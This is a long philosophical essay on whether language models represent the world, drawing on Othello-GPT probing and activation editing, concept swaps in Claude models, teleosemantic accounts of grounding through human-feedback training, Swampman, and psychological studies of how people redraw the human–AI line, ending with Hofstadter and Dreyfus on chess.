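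A successful probe does not prove that the network keeps a record of the board. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that, because the moves determine the position, a nonlinear probe might have computed the position itself. The activations might also contain information that the network never uses, just as footprints contain information about a walker's weight that she doesn't use to walk.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose a square in a board position and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square differently. Then they let the network finish its calculation. If the board had *N* legal moves after the edit, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

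Judged against the edited board, the network's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its predictions without the edit. In a second set of positions, where no legal game could have led to the edited board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second set is the most impressive part of the experiment, because the network cannot have learned from its training games which moves are legal on those boards.

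*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analogy in which someone playing Othello hears calls that nearly always name legal next moves, then finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The player would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the board. The evidence would be even stronger if someone swapped one of the seeds and the next calls were legal only on the altered board, which is roughly what happened in the editing experiment.

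The edits worked best when the researchers repeated them in several layers. In one example, they changed a disc in the fifth layer and the sixth changed it back, presumably because that layer could still use information about the actual moves. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper on which several layers gradually work out the board while using what is already there.

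### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by the wrong categories, black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right up to 99.6 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. The new categories make sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves, because it can apply the same rule on every turn.

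This also made editing simpler. The weights of a linear probe give a direction in the space of possible activations, so Nanda and colleagues could change a square by adding a vector:

*x*′ = *x* + *αp*,

where *x* is the network's activation vector, *p* is the direction for, say, "mine" on that square, and *α* controls the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way led to 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction led to only 0.02, compared with 2.73.

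The linear result largely answers the worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the state of the board, since a weighted sum is too simple to follow a series of captures. A probe could still get many squares right just from where players had placed their discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore calculated how accurate a probe could be if it ignored every later change of colour. The linear probe for black and white was less accurate than this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

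### When a correlation is a representation

Activations can correlate with the board without representing it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science, for saying that a network's activations represent some property:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
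2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe tests the information condition. If *Z* is the state of a square and *h* the activations, the information they share is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the square and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once one knows the activations. A probe's average penalty for its predictions cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low penalty proves that the activations contain a good deal of information about the square.

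Information is not enough for representation, because it does not distinguish accuracy from error. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that shift what she sees, so she reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her internal states carry as much information about what is in front of her as those of someone without prisms, but hers lead her to the wrong place.

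Harding would test whether a system uses information about a property by removing that information, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system performs worse. Since nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, the edit has to ensure that no plausible probe can recover it. The Othello edits are more informative than simple removal, because damage to almost any part of a network can make its output worse but would hardly ever produce the correct moves for a different board. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square affected a given prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the most effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

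The edits also show that the network's record of the board can be wrong, because after an edit it no longer matches the actual game and the network predicts illegal moves as a result. An error that no researcher caused would be better evidence. To look for one, researchers could take the illegal moves predicted by the championship version and check what a probe reads just before each. If the probe reads a disc as the wrong colour, and the move would have been legal if the disc had been that colour, the network has misrepresented the board without any interference.

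*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success at a particular task, so whether a system represents things correctly is not enough to explain whether it succeeds. That may be true, but we also need the condition to say *what* a state represents. If nothing counted as an error for Othello-GPT, we could describe any wrong board as a correct record of something else, just as we could call Dennett's coin detector a perfect detector of quarters-or-slugs.

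What counts as an error depends on the task, which Harding stipulates, so on this account a network represents something only relative to a task a researcher has specified. Other theories take the standard of correctness from the history of selection or training that produced the state. Othello-GPT meets all three of Harding's conditions if its task is to predict legal moves. It was trained only to predict tokens, so it is also a good counterexample to the "just an X" inference that a system trained this way can do nothing else.

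### From board games to language

Othello is a favourable case because the moves completely determine the board, whereas a text about a town leaves out almost everything about the town. Researchers also knew what to look for, though they still began with the wrong categories.

There is some evidence that text-only models learn the structure of things outside language. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words in these models resembles the way humans perceive colours. This resemblance alone satisfies only the information condition, because it doesn't show that the models used the arrangement to predict anything.

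More recent work tests for use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ,

which measures how a small change to that layer's vector *h*ℓ affects the final vectors, from which the model computes its next tokens. They averaged this over a thousand prompts and over present and later positions in the text. The result gives a direction in the layer for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations in the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point.

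The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of activation in the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

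Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "ant" direction simply contained some of the direction for "6". Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer.

The same swap can also affect several kinds of answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Swaps among countries, months, animals and number words succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

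Another experiment shows why the choice of task matters. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the passage. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must therefore use some other information about the language when it writes. A model may use a feature labelled "Spanish" to answer questions about Spanish but not to write it.

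The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't settle this. The findings bear more directly on representation, because the swaps satisfy the use condition for particular tasks. The swaps also satisfy the misrepresentation condition, as the Othello edits do, since a model in the "ant" state gives the wrong number of legs for an animal that spins webs.

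### Do good predictions require a model of the world?

A system can predict well without representing whatever produced its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) suggests that good predictions can rest on shortcuts. For example, a network trained to predict a taxi's next turn might learn that taxis usually stay on the large avenues. This would work on most journeys even if the network had no consistent map of the city, but it would fail when a closed road forced the taxi to take an unusual route.

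Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts too. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. This became more common towards the end, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves and the network may need little information beyond which squares are empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict moves, a description that is too simple for these late positions.

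However, when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board in 1,000 late positions, the network still made only 0.11 errors on average, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. People similarly drive a familiar route out of habit but can still work out a detour. The objection is a good reason not to infer a world model from accurate predictions alone, but it is much weaker where researchers have changed a particular internal state and the output has changed as expected.

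Cappelen and Dever offer a different reply, based on how people follow the rules of grammar. A speaker might produce most of her sentences by rough shortcuts, such as altering sentences she remembers, and correct the shortcuts whenever they break the rules. Cappelen and Dever think she would still be following the rules, even if the rules played no direct part in producing a given sentence. The checking could even happen outside her head, in her community's practices. By this standard, a model might reason logically even if researchers find no logical steps inside it.

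That may be a reasonable account of rule-following, but it does not show that a model represents the world. If a network predicted legal moves entirely by shortcuts that training had corrected, we might say that it followed the rules of Othello, but it would have no internal representation of the board to edit. The shortcuts would also have to work well enough in unusual cases, which the taxi example puts in doubt.

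### Labels and contents

Cappelen and Dever are equally doubtful about attempts to prove that models have mental states by looking inside them. In their example, researchers studying a network that identifies animals in pictures find the image that most strongly activates one of its neurons, decide that it looks like a dog's snout and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers are the ones who called it a snout. Similarly, if scientists found that a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina became active whenever you thought about Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

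This is a good objection to labels based on how a pattern looks to a researcher. The labels in the Othello experiments have a better basis because they predict what happens when someone changes the activations. If stimulating the Argentina-shaped pattern made you name Buenos Aires when asked for the capital of Aristotle's country, and Spanish when asked for its language, the label "Argentina" would no longer seem arbitrary. The swap from France to China passed a test of this kind. The Jacobian lens labels each direction with the word it makes the model more likely to output, so researchers do not choose those labels by inspection. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that such findings, combined with further philosophical argument, could support conclusions about content.

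Some of their objection survives, because a grid of lamps that changed between red and green under the same rules could have generated the same Othello sequences. Training would then have produced the same network, and every edit would have had the same effect. The experiments therefore show that the network represents a grid of squares, each in one of three states, but not that it represents discs rather than lamps. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. It too tested whether they had learned the layout of the board only "up to isomorphism", that is, as a pattern of relations.

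The same is true of the "France" direction in Claude. Its effects on answers about capitals and languages show that it plays the role of a particular country in the model's calculations. But that role does not determine what the direction refers to, as with horses and schmorses. As externalists, Cappelen and Dever would look outside the network for whatever makes it about France.

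## Training by human feedback as a source of reference

The process that trained the network is one possible source of reference. Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Millikan's view that words survive because of what they do for speakers and hearers is one of these theories, but philosophers developed them mainly to explain how animals' internal states can be about things.

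### The frog's fly detector

Dennett's frog snaps at lead pellets as well as flies because certain cells in its eye fire whenever a small dark object moves past. The firing carries information about small dark moving things in both cases, much as smoke carries information about fire. If representation were only a matter of carrying information in this way, the frog could not make a mistake.

Teleosemantics explains the mistake through the frog's ancestry. Frogs have these cells because the firing often led earlier frogs to a meal. The cells' function is therefore to help catch food, as a heart's function is to pump blood. A heart that stops pumping has failed at its function, although it still obeys the laws of physics. The cells similarly fail when they send the frog after a pellet, because they signal food where there is none.

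A detector with this function does not have to be right very often. An animal that hides from every passing shadow will usually hide when there is no predator, but it may live longer than one that fails to notice a hawk even once.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's cells represent. On Millikan's theory, it is food. Karen Neander thought it was something small, dark and moving, in which case the cells represent the pellet correctly even though the frog gets no food. Dennett thought that nothing in the history of selection settles the matter. The problem becomes serious when the reward comes from a person's opinion instead of a fly.

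### Five senses of grounding

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they released as a preprint in April 2023 and published in final form in February 2026. They restate Harnad's grounding problem for systems that calculate with vectors. The question is whether a model's vectors could have original intentionality, which means being about things in the world without anyone interpreting them that way.

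Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding":

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to what it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects "dog" to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog.
- **Relational grounding** connects "dog" to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- **Communicative grounding** is the process by which two speakers come to use "dog" in the same way.
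- **Epistemic grounding** connects "dog" to a store of information about dogs, such as a database.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because connecting the word "dog" to an image or a database entry raises the question of what makes either one about dogs. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may come entirely from the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

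The argument works against Harnad's proposal if sensory representations are just more items inside the system. But an eye or a camera is also in contact with the thing it records. According to Rhee, the final version of the paper counts this direct contact as a kind of sensorimotor grounding too and denies that reference requires it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that an internal state is referentially grounded if it carries information about something in the world and a selection process kept it *because* it carried that information. The system must also use the information, as Harding required.

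The condition about information is easy to meet. What people write about uranium depends partly on what uranium is like, so text carries information about uranium, and the states a model forms by learning from text can carry it too. The connection is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it. In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that text-only models differ substantially from animals because they depend entirely on such indirect connections.

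The condition about history is harder to meet, because developers first train a model only to predict text. One might therefore expect training to keep whatever helps prediction, whether or not it relates to uranium.

### Rewarding true answers

Their main argument concerns the later stage of training, in which people compare a model's answers. In their example, judges rank the answers only by truthfulness, and direct preference optimisation adjusts the model to fit the rankings.

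Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia. The judges prefer answer *a*, "Canberra", to answer *b*, "Sydney". The method's standard penalty is

−log σ(*β*[log(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) − log(*p*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*))]),

where *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney, the penalty is about 0.69. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.22 (with *β* = 1).

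Like the formula for predicting text, this one has no term for Australia or for truth. The facts affect training only through the judges, who prefer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital.

Suppose one pattern of activity in the network depends on where a country's government sits, and another on how famous each city is. The fame pattern makes "Sydney" more likely, and it would also favour Toronto over Ottawa and Istanbul over Ankara. Over many such questions, training will reduce the fame pattern's influence on the answers and increase that of the government pattern. Training then keeps the government pattern because it carries information about capitals, so according to teleosemantics, carrying that information is its function. If the pattern later leads the model to name the wrong city, it has misrepresented something, as the frog's cells do when they respond to a pellet. A model can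 therefore make many factual errors and still have grounded states.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe what training could do, but they don't report an experiment showing that it does. Someone could test for it by editing the government pattern before and after this stage of training and comparing how much the answers change. The edit should change the answers more after training if judges rank them by truth, but not if they rank the same answers by politeness.

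Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if training by human feedback, a "relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, since models are already impressive before anyone ranks their answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied in a 2025 revision that being impressive is irrelevant, because simple animals have states that represent things and a complicated system might have none. They have since noted that this stage of training has become increasingly central to what models can do.

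The reply is right about impressiveness, but Grindrod's worry has a stronger version. A network may well have a "Texas" feature, and use it to get from "Dallas" to "Austin", before any judge ranks its answers. It is hard to believe that this feature represents nothing until the ranking begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière can avoid this consequence only if text prediction alone can sometimes ground a state.

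### What prediction alone can select

They think it can, though more tentatively. They reason that there are vastly more descriptions of situations than situations, so a network with limited storage can predict more text by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Training to predict text therefore favours internal states that track what the text is about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT. The network's record of the board survived training because it helped the network predict legal moves. The record's function is therefore to carry information about the board, and the record is wrong when it doesn't match the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains. Othello has fixed rules and a fixed set of squares, and a move is either legal or not, whereas most writing has no such rules.

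Most writing also contains mistakes, which the Othello games did not. If people often write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a network will predict their sentences better if it can tell when a writer is likely to make this mistake. Training on prediction rewards the network for tracking what people say, which matches the facts only where people are mostly right. Judges who rank answers by truth reward only true answers, at least when they know the facts. But a network that keeps track of both the real capital and the popular mistake may predict text best, so training on prediction doesn't necessarily stop a network from tracking the facts.

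Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that grounding could arise while a trained model is running. In an experiment they cite, a prompt gave a model examples that matched colour words with numerical colour coordinates, and the model had to continue the pattern. Its success depended on what the colours were like. They think the prompt sets up a task that depends on the colours in this way, and that the calculation then selects patterns of activity that suit the task. This stretches the idea of selection a long way. The frog's cells exist because earlier ones worked, but a pattern that arises during a single calculation has no earlier successes to explain it.

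### Images and bodies

If this account is correct, a model trained only on text can refer to things, so reference requires neither images nor a body. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these are not sufficient either. For example, they doubt that the states of CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions, refer to anything in the world, because its training rewards only correct matches.

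They seem to judge CLIP too harshly. A caption about a dog fits a photograph because there was a dog in front of the camera. There are also far more possible photographs of dogs than a network could memorise. If the need to save storage can give Othello-GPT a state whose function is to track the board, it could also give CLIP one whose function is to track dogs.

Their argument about bodies is stronger. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. Nobody trains the language model on whether the robot succeeds, so the robot's successes and failures don't affect which of the model's states survive. The body therefore adds nothing to what the model's words refer to, even if the robot is holding the cup they are about.

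This part of the subject has changed most since 2023. Coelho Mollo and Millière now think the most interesting cases are systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with the robot's movements and tasks. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot get something done. The comparison with the frog is much closer for these systems, because a robot that reaches for a cup that isn't there will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone thinks.

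None of this is meant to show that a system understands anything. Cells in our visual cortex represent edges without knowing what an edge is. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same claim about the states of language models, and add that these states may not correspond to human concepts. A pattern that researchers label "capital" might track something we have no word for, such as a mixture of a city's political importance and how often certain kinds of document mention it.

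### Truth and approval

Judges can only reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, they would rank "Sydney" first, and training would keep whatever produced that answer. One might therefore say that the function of the model's states is to track what judges will accept.

The problem resembles the dispute over whether the frog's cells represent flies or small dark things, but it is harder to resolve for the model. There is some reason to say that the frog's cells are for detecting food, because a pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed the frog. But a convincing falsehood from the model receives the same reward as the truth.

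Coelho Mollo and Millière say that debates about exactly what a state represents are misguided, because a theory of representation should be judged by how well it explains behaviour. But the two descriptions here predict different behaviour. If the states track approval, the model should repeat its judges' mistakes as confidently as it gives correct answers.

The best response is to consider how the judges form their opinions. If they look up each answer in a good atlas, they approve of "Canberra" because it is the capital, and a state in the model that tracks capitals will earn approval for that reason. But most judges cannot check how many people lived in Constantinople in the year 900, so a state that tracks plausible-sounding numbers will earn approval just as well. The argument therefore supports grounding for facts that judges check and gives little support elsewhere. Coelho Mollo and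 Millière accept a similar limit, since they apply the argument only to domains where the training emphasised accuracy. Some training also needs no judges. If developers reward a model for code that passes a test, code that only looks as if it would pass earns no reward.

Students also get marks for what their teachers accept, and we don't conclude that their beliefs about Canberra are about their teachers' opinions. But students could already think about cities before anyone marked their work. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain how a model's states come to be about cities in the first place.

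### Whose function is it?

Even if the judges are always right, only the judges care about the truth. Wojciech Kryszak objects along these lines in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post. Engineers also tune a simple controller, such as an oven thermostat, until it does what they want. In both cases humans decide what counts as success, so if the controller's states have only derived content, the model's should too.

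Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state gets its content from whether that content depends on an interpreter. The same distinction is also the answer to Dennett's argument that natural selection makes our own intentionality derived.

Unlike natural selection, the judges interpret the model's answers. They read "Canberra" as the name of a city before they decide whether to reward it. Parents also interpret a child's words when they correct her for calling a cow a horse, but her later thoughts about horses don't depend on her parents' continuing to interpret them. The judges don't interpret the model's internal states, and training has finished by the time most people use the model. Their role is therefore compatible with original intentionality.

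This reply also applies to Kryszak's controller. If engineers kept a particular setting because it made the device respond correctly to temperature, teleosemantics seems to imply that the device has a very simple state that is about temperature. Some philosophers will accept this because such a state is far from a belief, but anyone who finds it absurd needs to add a further condition.

### Swampman

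Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp as he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that Swampman could not mean anything by "house", because he had never learned the word from houses or from people who talked about them.

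Coelho Mollo and Millière reach the same conclusion about a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random initial parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but none of its states would have a function, so there would be no basis for calling any of them correct or incorrect. Even brief training could start to provide that basis.

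In a second version, the network learns only to predict text but ends up, by luck, with the same parameters as a model also trained on human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière think its states would have only whatever grounding prediction can provide. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its parameters result from the original's training.

Many people find it unbelievable that Swampman refers to nothing, since he would seem to himself to be thinking about his house. Externalists already accept that two identical networks could refer to different animals, horses and schmorses, because of their different histories. But this does not commit them to saying that a system with no history refers to nothing. They could instead hold that Swampman starts to refer to houses as soon as he sees one.

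The example does show that teleosemantics is not a disguised way of favouring humans, because the theory implies that the internal states of a perfect physical replica of a man have no content, while those of a chatbot may have some.

### Something at stake

Some philosophers think Swampman's lack of a history matters less than the fact that he will soon be hungry and will die if he doesn't eat.

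John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that people understand stories partly because they care what happens to others and to themselves. Enactivists, who explain minds by how living things keep themselves alive, make the more basic demand that a system have something at stake in what it does. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs the sugar to survive, so it matters to the bacterium whether it swims the right way. A language model is no better or worse off if it says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training may change its parameters in response, but the change does it no harm.

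This difference doesn't depend on how well a system performs. A bacterium has something at stake even though it can't answer any questions, and a chatbot could answer all of them correctly with nothing at stake. The difference doesn't separate humans from other animals either, so the charge of human exceptionalism doesn't apply.

Teleosemanticists can reply that nothing has to matter to a system for its states to represent something. A state needs only a standard of correctness, which selection provides. A cell in the visual cortex represents edges, even though nothing matters to the cell. An enactivist will answer that the cell belongs to an animal that needs to see. That is true, but the animal's needs don't explain why the cell represents edges rather than colours. The explanation depends on what the cell responds to and how the brain uses that response.

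Needs are even less help in explaining what a name refers to. Someone can think about Canberra without caring about it, and a robot that had to find electricity to keep running would not thereby have any connection with Canberra. Having something at stake may be necessary for thinking at all, but it cannot determine what a particular thought is about.

It is therefore more plausible as a condition on understanding, which was Haugeland's subject, than as a condition on representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept it as a condition on understanding, because they never claim that a model understands its answers. Enactivists who also want it to be a condition on representation would have to explain why a state that tracks capitals, and persists because it tracks them, is not yet about capitals.

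## Whether people redraw the line when machines succeed

Haugeland complained that computers don't care about anything decades before chatbots could discuss a story, so he did not invent this condition to exclude them. But most people may choose their conditions by looking at what machines can't yet do. Psychologists have tested part of this suspicion, and one can check another part by comparing what critics of AI wrote before and after a machine succeeded.

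### The "AI effect"

In 2023 the social psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants in all, on whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that Santoro and Monin got the idea from conversations about AlphaGo, a program that was beating the world's best Go players. These conversations tended to drift towards what AI still couldn't do.

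Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes that they thought humans share with AI and ten that they thought were distinctive to humans:

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
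| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check this division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

About 800 people took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable qualities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings, a result Santoro and Monin call the "AI effect".

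Santoro and Monin ran three more experiments to test other explanations. Articles about AI often describe a nonhuman thing in human terms, and this alone might make readers think about what is special about people. Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Santoro and Monin concluded that neither possibility accounted for the effect. In the last experiment, they only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the ratings still rose.

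"Using language" is on the shared list, while "holding beliefs" and "having desires" are on the distinctive one, so the respondents thought that AI came close to humans in using language but fell far short in having beliefs. This is awkward for Cappelen and Dever, who rely on ordinary people's judgments about ChatGPT but hold that answering questions requires beliefs. They could reply that few of the respondents had talked to a modern chatbot. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous.

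These results support only part of the charge of exceptionalism. Participants attached more importance to the attributes that machines seemed to lack, including beliefs and desires. But they rated logic, language and memory as no less essential than before, although Santoro and Monin had predicted that these ratings would fall. Language arguably became less important relative to the attributes whose ratings rose, but that is a much milder change than deciding that language was never important.

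The participants also rated what is essential to being *human*, not what is required for understanding. After reading about AI, someone might think that love is central to human life and still believe that a chatbot understands her questions. The effect also need not come from wounded pride. If you had just read about Germany and were asked what is essential to being French, you would probably put more weight on speaking French than if you had read about trees.

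### Later experiments

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found almost the reverse in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In one experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, the capacity to think and act. A second group read that robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, were still in their infancy, and a control group read nothing. All three groups then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

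The average was 4.65 for those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 for the control group and 5.20 for those who had read about primitive robots. The two groups of readers differed by 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a medium-sized effect. In another experiment, ratings for agency fell again, but those for "experience", which includes desires, personality and emotions, did not change. These participants seemed to attach less importance to what machines had acquired, without attaching more to the rest.

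Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found no fall because they asked about abilities people have long shared with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. This can't be the whole explanation, since Santoro and Monin's shared list also included language and communication. The rating scale is a more likely reason. Someone who learns that ChatGPT can plan may decide that planning is more essential for robots than she had thought. Her rating will then fall even if she still considers planning just as essential for humans. The experiments therefore don't establish that people downgrade an ability once machines have it.

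In the remaining experiment, all 330 participants read about advances in robots. Half then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had agency like ours. The other half read that it was not enough because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different, an argument similar to Block's objection to Turing. This second group felt less strongly that the boundary between humans and machines was blurring (4.02 against 5.66 on a seven-point scale). They also rated agency as more essential for humans, although *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports that which argument people read accounted for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in these ratings. An argument like Block's can apparently make people feel less threatened, which gives them a motive to accept it whether or not it is sound.

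Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), however, found in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* that people considered mental attributes less unique to humans after exposure to language models. This is compatible with the AI effect, because something, such as lungs, can be essential to humans without being unique to them. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that attributing human abilities to machines can lead people to judge other humans as less human. When the machines had abilities incompatible with being human, people instead contrasted humans with machines.

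Judgments of art look more like a double standard. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as AI-made, especially if they believed that only humans are creative. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar bias against AI creative writing that was very hard to overcome. But people may reasonably care where a work came from, as the buyer of a forged Vermeer does. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, it is an open question whether the bias will last as such writing becomes common.

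### Hofstadter on chess

For centuries, the standard answer to what sets humans apart was language and reason. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces this answer to Aristotle, who thought that only humans have *logos*, or reason. Logic teachers passed the idea on until the nineteenth century with the tree of Porphyry, a diagram that classified humans as rational animals. The answer mostly distinguished humans from other animals, and computers made a different contrast necessary.

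In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recorded a saying he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The idea is that once someone has programmed a mental ability, people stop regarding it as essential to real thinking. Hofstadter's forecast about chess in the same book later became a test of the saying.

He predicted that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat every human player. Some programs might be able to, but they would have general intelligence, and such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Research on chess masters gave this view some support. It suggested that they examine rather few moves and rely on seeing meaningful patterns on the board, instead of searching through millions of positions.

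IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game in February 1996 and in a match in May 1997, when it could examine about 200 million positions per second. It could do nothing except play chess. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought," and said that he now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought a machine could play chess well without thinking deeply, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

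Hofstadter had not lowered his opinion of chess merely because a machine had won, so his case is not the perfect example of Tesler's saying that it appears to be. He had predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and then Deep Blue, which was obviously not generally intelligent, beat the champion. He could either give up the prediction or conclude, absurdly, that Deep Blue was intelligent after all. He also kept to his 1979 standard that an intelligent program would be able to do much more than play chess.

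Hofstadter also stopped dismissing machines. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later he said in interviews that newer systems had shaken his most basic beliefs about the mind and that he feared they would soon leave humans far behind. He found this deeply upsetting, so he can hardly have changed his mind out of pride.

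### Dreyfus on what computers can't do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early AI. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later, an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him at chess, which delighted AI researchers. He replied that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had not claimed that chess programs would never improve.

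He did make claims about what was possible, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that programmers could deal completely with simple games, because a computer can check every possibility. They could deal only partly with chess, because it has too many possibilities to check, and good players manage by zeroing in on the promising part of the board. He thought everyday language was out of reach of this approach, because understanding it requires practical know-how that nobody can write down as facts and rules.

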